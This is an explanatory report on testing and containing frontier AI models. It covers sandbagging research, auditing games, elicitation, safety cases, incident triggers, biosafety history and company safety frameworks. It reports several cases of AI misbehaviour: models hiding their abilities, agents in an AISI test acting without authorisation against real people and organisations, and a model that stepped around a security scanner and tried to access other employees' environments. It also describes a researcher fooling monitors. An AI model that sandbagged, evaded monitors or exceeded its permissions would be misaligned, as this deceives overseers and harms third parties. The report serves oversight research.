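Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models can sometimes do this when someone prompts them to, but that AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. Ordinary causes are therefore more likely to explain a low score. But the summary dates from January 2026, and a model that sandbagged successfully would leave little evidence.

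Because natural examples are scarce, researchers deliberately build models that hide abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples.

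Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing the strongest models, because human experts may be unable to give good demonstrations of tasks that a model does better than they do. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the researchers could recognise a good answer and their starting examples were not too poor. Hofstätter and colleagues also studied elicitation with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

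#### An attempt to catch sandbagging models

Telling which models are hiding an ability is harder than recovering the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, run mainly by AISI, in which one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. To mislead the second team, the first gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three of the other models for sandbaggers.

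The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

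This ambiguity matters less for containment than for detecting deception. If one demonstration raises model 5's score from 45% to 65%, the model can score 65%, whatever the reason for its lower score. The developer should therefore compare 65% with the threshold.

However, the demonstration has to come from the right test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one group of problems often unlocked performance on others. But in the AISI experiment, neither training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging nor training them to stop refusing worked. A developer that wants to uncover hidden hacking ability should therefore include hacking tasks in the training, rather than rely on a model that has only learned to comply.

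Even that may fail with stronger models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more easily than models that hide them for reasons of their own. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues similarly argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that success with an easily persuaded test model is weak evidence that a method would work on a more capable one. They trained a model to withhold only the software flaws that a weaker overseer would probably miss, and it resisted prompting better than earlier test models did.

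Developers can also consider indirect evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so sustained sandbagging would be difficult for them. The company lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They based their review on the report alone.

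A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### When containment lowers the score

An offline model can't look up documentation, download a program or check for a published solution, but an attacker's copy of the same model could. Strict containment can therefore make a model look less capable than it would be outside the test, and the developer might then use the low score to justify weaker containment.

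AISI used to allow internet access in its hacking tests so that they would not understate what a model could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents needed to download tools, and that testers wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The testers also switched off the developers' classifiers. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

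AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and has added live monitoring. It is also building finer controls for its practice networks, to keep the tests realistic without giving agents access to the whole internet. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it made the first changes, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

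A developer can make sandboxed tests more realistic by including common tools and a stored copy of the web. It can also estimate how much the restrictions lower scores by testing an older, weaker model with and without them. Suppose that model scores 30% offline and 38% with carefully filtered internet access, a difference of about 0.36 in log-odds. If model 5 scores 52% offline, adding 0.36 to its log-odds gives about 61%, just over the threshold.

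The correction is probably too small if the newer model is better at using what it finds online. Testers should also compare the results task by task, because internet access may help little with a puzzle that contains everything the model needs but help a lot with an attack that depends on recently published information. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave their model a browser because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved scores on biology tests.

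### Setting an upper limit

Better elicitation raises the known lower limit on what a model can do, but developers deciding whether to relax containment need an upper limit. They can't prove an upper limit that holds for every possible attacker, but they can test what an attacker with particular resources could achieve, and choose resources that few real attackers would have.

#### Fine-tuning for the worst case

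Wallace and colleagues took this approach with gpt-oss. They played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning systems and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and used OpenAI's best internal methods to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they combined web browsing with specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

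They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the team's own biology tests and lower on the others. Even after the extra training, it was worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Across four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

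This is much stronger evidence than a test of the version intended for release, but it sets an upper limit only for attackers with similar methods and budgets. Someone might later find a better scaffold or training method, and nobody can withdraw published weights. The comparison with other open models understates what those models could do, because the team did not fine-tune them in the same way.

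The fine-tuned copy needs even closer guarding than an ordinary test copy without refusals, because the extra training has also made it more capable.

#### Testing led by experts

Specialists can find out why a model fails a test, which an automatic score often doesn't show. A security expert might notice that the model found the right flaw but misread an error message. If a single hint lets it finish the attack, a better scaffold could probably supply the same help, so the developer should assume the model could carry out the attack.

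Experts can also work with the model and supply whatever it lacks. If they still can't complete the harmful task, that is good evidence that a less skilled user couldn't either. If they succeed, the developer has to compare them with similar experts working without the model, since they might have managed alone. This kind of testing is slow and depends on choosing the right experts. The auditing experiment shows that skilled people can reach the wrong answer even after 160 hours of work.

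#### What repeated failure can show

A series of failures limits how often a model could succeed, just as test runs without an escape attempt limit how often it might try to escape. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3 / n.

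| Tries without a success | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty failed attempts are weak evidence of safety when one success would be catastrophic and attackers can keep trying. An attacker with a 6% success rate should expect about six successes in 100 tries.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker uses the same set-up as the testers. If all 50 tries failed because the sandbox lacked a necessary program, another 3,000 would fail for the same reason. Testers should vary the prompts, tools and tasks before adding more repetitions.

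### How good the test has to be

In the earlier calculation for model 5, a clean result from the closed simulation left a 9% chance of danger, assuming the test catches 80% of dangerous models. If it catches only 50%, it misses 155 of the 310 dangerous models in every 1,000 and still clears 621 safe ones. A model with a clean result then has a 20% chance (155 / 776) of being dangerous.

That is just under the break-even probability of 22%. Relaxing containment would save $20 million and add about $18 million in expected losses. The net gain of about $2 million is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so it would be wiser to keep the strict level. The test's value for this decision also falls, from about $8 million to about $1.6 million.

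The minimum catch rate for relaxing containment, about 43% in the earlier calculation, also depends on the other figures. With a catch rate of 50%, for example, the developer could relax containment only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about 21% of safe models. A test that wrongly flags many safe models clears fewer of them, so dangerous models make up a larger share of those that pass.

Poor elicitation affects the forecast as well as the test. If it lowered model 4's score by five points, the corrected forecast would put model 5's chance of being above the threshold at about 47%. The test would then have to catch about 71% of dangerous models before a clean result could justify the standard level. A developer that has tested all its models with the same weak tools could therefore start with too low a forecast and then trust a clean result too much because it seems to confirm that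 forecast.

#### Estimating the catch rate

To estimate the catch rate directly, the developer could take several models known to have dangerous capabilities, train them to hide those capabilities in different ways, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many of the altered models the testers flag. The testers should not know how many models were altered or how. The ordinary models are needed to measure how often the test raises a false alarm.

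But small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The last column below gives the lowest catch rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Dangerous models caught | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% |

Catching 7 out of 10 would not be enough to show that the test meets the 43% minimum, even though 70% is well above it. The AISI auditing experiment used ten models, including the honest ones, across a trial game and the final game, which Taylor and colleagues say was too few to estimate detection rates.

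Even a large trial might measure the wrong thing. Ten altered copies of one model may share a weakness that makes them all easy to catch, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Models that researchers train to hide an ability may also differ from models that learn to hide one on their own, or that fail because of a poor scaffold.

Another difficulty for the developer in the example is that it may have no model above its 60% threshold, since model 4 scored only 35%. It could set a lower practice threshold, such as 20%, and check whether the test catches hidden versions of model 4. This would show whether the method can recover abilities at that level, but a stronger model might be harder to catch.

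The developer can also check its past decisions by keeping old models and retesting them when it has better tools, more computing power and new kinds of fine-tuning. If a model that once scored 35% now scores 65%, the original test missed a dangerous model. With enough of these comparisons, the developer could calculate a catch rate based on natural failures. However, the results come months or years after the original decisions, when the developer is usually running different tests on much stronger models.

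## When containment can be lowered and when it must be raised

A developer can justify weaker containment by showing that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, that the remaining safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model would not try. Each argument needs different evidence, and a sudden jump in capability affects each one differently.

### Arguments for relaxing containment

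The capability argument is the easiest to test. If a model can't break into well-defended systems, it matters much less who is using it or what it tends to do. But the argument may fail as soon as the model improves. Suppose model 5 in the worked example scores 50% after thorough elicitation, below the 60% threshold. If the developer then does the extra reinforcement learning considered earlier, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the score rises to about 62%. To stay below the threshold through that training, the model would have to start at about 47% or less, and lower still to allow for error in the forecast.

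The safeguard argument accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on the barriers that will remain. Testers check it by attacking those barriers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion is reassuring only while models have to write out their plans where a monitor can read them. A model that could plan equally well without writing anything down would have the same advantage as the researcher.

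A jump in capability weakens some safeguards more than others. A monitor has to recognise what the model is doing, which becomes harder as the model gets better at hiding it. A stronger model still has no network access on a disconnected machine, though it might be better at persuading staff to connect the machine. Developers can build in a margin of safety by testing safeguards against attackers more capable than the model, such as security experts with inside knowledge.

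The behaviour argument is the only one that could still hold however capable a model becomes, because a model that reliably stays within its instructions is safe even if it could do great damage. But it is the hardest to support with evidence. Training that makes a model more capable may also change its behaviour, and a more capable model may be better at recognising tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Good behaviour also gives little protection if the model is stolen, since a thief can retrain it.

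When a new model is much more capable than the last one, the developer has to repeat the capability tests and the attacks on the safeguards, and treat the previous model's good behaviour as only weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

Anthropic used all three arguments in its August 2026 risk report. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment does exist, the behaviour argument has failed, and Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, which it claims are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale, which would weaken two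 of the arguments at once.

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

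The reason for the low risk matters as much as the conclusion when choosing containment. If risk is low because the safeguards are strong, they may also be enough for a somewhat better model. But if the models are just not capable enough, Anthropic would need new evidence before applying the conclusion to their successors. The review was also relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions.

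In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR had much more access this time, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The second review doesn't overturn the first, because they cover different dangers, but it suggests that Anthropic can't count on limited capability for long.

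### Safety cases for training

A safety case sets out such arguments in a form that others can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is safe to deploy, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, including training and fine-tuning.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies safety cases to reinforcement learning runs that are already under way. The company's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, and it is still working on a framework to turn them into firm rules.

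For model 5, such a document might claim that training can safely continue under strict containment until the next checkpoint test. To support this, the developer would need evidence that the model is unlikely to gain a dangerous ability before then, that the sandbox has withstood attacks by stronger opponents, and that staff can stop the run in time. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, such as how much reinforcement learning it plans to do and which tools the model will have. If any assumption stops being true, the developer has to make the case again.

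Moving a model to a new setting also requires a new case that its containment is adequate. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A well-tested research sandbox supports the decision to keep training, but it is weak evidence about what the model will do with an employee's files and permissions. Before staff use, reviewers need evidence about the model's behaviour and about monitoring on company systems. Before release, they also need to know how well the safeguards withstand outsiders trying to misuse the model.

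#### How they fall short of aviation and nuclear power

Engineers in older industries can support their safety cases with much better measurements than AI developers can. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and engineers can work towards that figure using the failure rates of known parts. AI developers have no comparable record, and Anthropic uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" in its main claims. According to Cotra, no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

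It is also harder to decide what an AI safety case should cover. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too narrow, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control. This boundary is easy to get wrong with AI. In the Hugging Face break-in, a safety case for a single agent in its own sandbox would have left out the shared service through which the agents made contact.

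Safety engineers specify the conditions in which a system will operate, and they usually consider its intended use, not deliberate attacks. An aircraft designer, for example, can list the weather and altitudes a plane must withstand. A general-purpose agent, however, may receive almost any task. It may also look for weaknesses in its own containment while it works, whereas a reactor may fail in unexpected ways but doesn't search for a way past its safety systems.

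The quality of independent review also differs. A nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to run the plant, whereas an AI developer that writes a safety case for its own training run may also approve it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that even Anthropic's 186-page report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment.

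These weaknesses limit how much confidence a safety case can justify. Writing one still helps with containment decisions, because the developer must state which argument they are relying on and what would prove that argument wrong. A reviewer can then look for the missing evidence, which is much harder when the decision rests on a general impression that the model is safe.

### Events that reopen the decision

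Long points out that safety assurance continues until engineers take a system out of service. The developer of an AI model should decide in advance which events will trigger a new assessment.

| Event | Evidence it weakens | What to do before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Earlier tests of capability and behaviour | Retest a new checkpoint for both |
| New tools or a better scaffold | Capability scores and the list of what the model can reach | Repeat the agent tests with the new set-up |
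| Agents working in groups | Tests of one agent at a time | Test the group and look for shared services |
| A surprising result | The forecast, or the test itself | Keep the stricter level until someone explains the result |
| An incident or near miss | Tests of the safeguards | Find the cause, strengthen the barrier and attack it again |

A developer that retests only when it trains a new model will miss some of these changes. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has therefore built automated tests that it can run more frequently, and experts still investigate in depth to check that those tests measure the right things. Developers should retest after any change that could affect what a model can do, even if the model keeps the same name.

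Groups of agents need their own assessment because they can make many attempts and share what they find. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a flaw in its sandbox. Among 1,000 independent agents, there is about a 63% chance that at least one finds a flaw. If the agents can communicate, the rest can then use the same flaw. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends limits on communication between agents and, where possible, single-use infrastructure.

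The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to one. They advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Restoring the old containment unchanged would mean relying on controls that had already failed.

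Near misses are especially useful because they are likely to be more common than serious incidents and can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure and that someone check that they have fixed it. Developers can follow these practices internally without waiting for a law.

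Raising containment should take less evidence than lowering it, because containment that is too loose is the harder mistake to correct. When OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools, without waiting for certainty. Before relaxing containment, a developer should have positive evidence that the weaker level is enough.

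### Pausing and restoring a model's internal use

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in 2026 with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem.

The model made the unauthorised public post described earlier because it followed a benchmark's general instructions instead of the staff's. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got around the scanner in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It said openly in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. A monitor that judged one action at a time could miss this, but one that followed the whole sequence had a good chance of catching it.

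Besides writing new tests, OpenAI changed the model's training. For example, it had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember made them behave better. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, and OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect what the model has done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI checked the new safeguards with the replay test described earlier. Replays are a good check because they use situations that really arose. But OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same action, partly because of randomness and partly because staff can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly. If the model behaves well in a replay, the safeguards may not have been tested at all. It would be better to replay each session several times and measure the share of attempted violations that the safeguards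 catch.

OpenAI judged all the actions that the safeguards missed in the replay to be of low severity, but some could have turned out worse. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. A reviewer should consider the potential harm of such actions as well as the actual harm.

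The model had not become less capable, so the decision to restore access relied on safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI kept access limited, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first safeguards conservative and was adjusting them to interrupt users less. Starting strict and then loosening makes sense, but the monitor also lets users continue a paused session if they think the alert is false. Those users want to finish their work, so someone else should check a sample of their decisions.

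### Steps that cannot be undone

The developer should first relax containment in ways it can reverse. It can give the model to a few more employees, allow longer sessions or approve one more tool, and withdraw any of these if something goes wrong. It can even shut down a public service. Each step also produces evidence about whether to take the next one, if someone is monitoring the results.

But withdrawing access does not undo what a model has already done with it. OpenAI quickly took down the result that its long-running model had published, but other people working on the same benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method. The disclosure was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one. Internet access is therefore less reversible than it looks, and should require stronger evidence than access to another internal tool.

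Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and users can remove both the safeguards and the good behaviour. The developer can then rely only on the argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, which has to hold even against elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing it was therefore more relevant than tests of its refusals. Anthropic also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from its models' internal use. A low risk of a mistake may be acceptable if staff can correct it, but not if it is permanent.

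### How biologists relaxed containment

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. They could put genes from a virus into a common bacterium, but did not know whether the altered bacterium might cause disease. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

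Their statement recommended making containment part of the design of every experiment and matching it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It divided experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and advised against some experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants admitted that their estimates were uncertain, so they recommended starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

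In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard precautions, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and filtered air. They also set levels of biological containment, which limited the bacterium's ability to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to maintain the foreign DNA in natural conditions. Riskier experiments needed a stronger combination of physical and biological containment, so that an organism released by mistake would be unlikely to survive. Encrypting an AI model's weights so that they run only on authorised chips would give similar protection if the weights were stolen.

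#### The polyoma experiments

These levels still rested largely on expert judgment. To test whether they were stricter than necessary, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH worked with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but is not known to cause disease in people. They did the work in a P4 laboratory, the strictest kind available, and published the results in *Science* in 1979.

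The team inserted the complete viral DNA into a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice became infected with polyoma. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the bacterial DNA, it could infect mice again. This showed that the test could detect an infection and that cloning had not destroyed the viral DNA. In related experiments, the team joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end inside a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this did infect some mice, but much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

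The experiment's design is a good model for testing under strict containment. The researchers chose a hazard that was easy to detect but unlikely to hurt anyone, and checked that their test could give a positive result. But they tested only one virus in one species of bacterium, and the infections from the doubled DNA showed that a seemingly small change in the construction could change the result.

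The NIH relied on expert meetings as well as this experiment. Experts meeting in 1977 had already concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, and another meeting in 1978 considered the risks of cloning viral DNA. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved most experiments with the laboratory strain to the lowest physical containment level. It relaxed requirements by class of experiment, as evidence about each class accumulated, and kept stricter requirements for experiments with more dangerous organisms.

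#### Samples from Mars

The rule for samples from Mars puts the burden of proof even more firmly on those who want to relax containment. It comes from the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body whose standards space agencies follow. Scientists must keep unsterilised samples in strict containment while they test them for signs of life and biological hazards. If they find any sign of a Martian organism that can reproduce, they must either sterilise the samples or keep them contained. Nobody has yet brought samples back from Mars, so the rule is untested.

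Sterilised portions can leave containment earlier, because their safety does not depend on the test results. They are less useful for finding life but still good for much of the chemistry. Similarly, an AI developer can let outside researchers study transcripts, with any dangerous details removed, before it lets them use the model.

#### Where the comparison fails

An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and hold back its dangerous capabilities until it is moved to less secure containment. A test that finds no danger could therefore be misleading, however often the testers repeat it. The polyoma experiment did not have this problem, because the bacteria could not recognise a laboratory and hold back.

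AI models also change much faster than laboratory bacteria. The strain of *E. coli* that biologists used was essentially the same organism in 1980 as in 1976, so they could spend three and a half years collecting evidence and still apply it. NASA stopped quarantining astronauts after three Moon landings had turned up no sign of life, since the Moon would be much the same on the next trip. AI developers rarely have that long. The scores of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges jumped within three months in 2025, so a study lasting several years would mostly describe models that the company no longer used. A developer can still follow the biologists' order by testing under strict containment first, then relaxing it for one kind of work at a time. But it should tie each relaxation to a particular version of the model and set of tools. When either changes, it should return to the stricter level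 until new tests justify relaxing containment again.

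## What company safety frameworks require before, during and after testing

Twelve AI developers had published their rules in frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among those eight, and these three treat untested models differently.

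Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers models with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers models that automate research or greatly speed it up.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets,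 and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. These levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. METR's comparison covers version 3.0, from September 2025, and later revisions may differ.

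| | Anthropic (3.4) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment? | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, and an extra analysis for a much more capable or riskier model | A deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, or a forecast of severe risk during development | Regular early-warning tests |
| What containment applies until the result? | The protections described in the last risk report | Safeguards for the level already established, and more if OpenAI forecasts Critical | No separate level for untested models |
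| What if the result is unclear? | Anthropic explains its judgment, with no default classification | An advisory group can ask for deeper tests | A score at the alert level leads to closer study |
| Do the rules cover models never meant for release? | Yes, if staff use them and they are significantly riskier than models already assessed | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, for large-scale internal use at advanced levels of machine-learning research |
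| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with oversight from a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| Are forecasts required? | Not for each model, but expected progress can trigger the research threshold | Not routinely, though two rules depend on them | Not separately, but the alert level must allow for growth before the next test |

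### Where a new model starts

None of the three companies specifies a containment level for an untested model, but each has a default, and these defaults resemble the starting rules that the hypothetical developer considered.

Anthropic's default is close to keeping a new model at the level of the last assessed model. Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the protections described in its risk reports, or to record and report any change. A new model therefore starts under the protections described for its predecessors. In the worked example, this rule put model 5 under standard containment.

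Staff could also use a new model for about seven months before a risk report covers it. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so a model first used the day after that date may not be covered until the next report. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, but it has 30 days from that determination, not from the model's first use. Anthropic may well test the model much earlier, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

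Google DeepMind in effect adds a margin by setting an alert level below each critical level, much like the alarm level for checkpoint tests in the worked example. OpenAI relies on forecasts for its highest level. This is the most demanding of the three approaches because someone has to make the forecast and decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

The rules for models that stay inside the company also leave gaps. Anthropic must cover, at a minimum, any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that is still in training, or that a few researchers use under close supervision, might fall outside the scope. OpenAI covers agents used solely by its own staff only if they are a substantial increase in capability, which the company may not know before testing them.

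In both companies, executives make the final decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves each risk report together with the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra check is useful here because competitive pressure is likely to be strongest in such cases. But an executive who underestimates a model's capabilities would not trigger it.

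A few other developers set their thresholds differently. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check these thresholds more easily, but a model can exceed a fixed score without being dangerous, or fall short of it because testers failed to draw out its full abilities. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model's classification can depend on what other tools are available, even though its ability to break out of a sandbox does not.

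### OpenAI's gap before a Critical finding

OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. But OpenAI has to develop and run a model to find out that it is Critical, and by then part of the development that the stricter safeguards should have covered is already over.

Several provisions of the framework cover part of this interval. The most important extends the extra safeguards to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as those that already have. However, the framework does not specify how likely that outcome has to be. Suppose the Critical threshold in the worked example were 60%. Model 5's central forecast is 54% and the top of its range is 73%, so whether it needs the extra safeguards would depend on whether OpenAI used the central forecast or, more cautiously, the top of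 the range.

OpenAI also promises to select a suitable checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. This is the closest the framework comes to requiring tests during training. But it does not specify an interval between tests, and most of the training may come after a single early test.

OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. This saves time but doesn't mean the safeguards are already in place.

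A model will usually reach High before it reaches Critical, and OpenAI must apply appropriate security controls to a High model during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against misaligned actions before large-scale internal deployment. This second requirement would apply before thousands of employees used the model as a coding agent. It probably would not apply to a reinforcement learning run or a capability test, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was in a capability test.

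#### A halt without a standard

For a Critical model, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The plan therefore depended on OpenAI noticing the approach of Critical capability early enough to write the missing standard.

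On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had not yet finished its rules for handling a Critical model. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework.

The halt rule also leaves unclear whether testing counts as further development. Staff may need to run more tests to confirm that a model is Critical. If the rule covers those tests, OpenAI would have to stop before it could confirm this. Otherwise, it could run its most hazardous test under safeguards meant for a less capable model. A better rule would stop training but allow further tests under containment strong enough for a Critical model.

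OpenAI's August statement set out changes in three areas: more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more alignment research. The first two protect models in development whose capability level nobody has confirmed. Together with the safety cases and reviews that OpenAI has since introduced, they cover much of the period that the 2025 framework leaves open. But until OpenAI writes these measures into the framework, it can choose whether to apply them to its next model.

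### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Precautionary classification treats a model as above a threshold unless the developer can rule that out. A lack of evidence is enough to trigger this classification, so it suits models that are hard to test.

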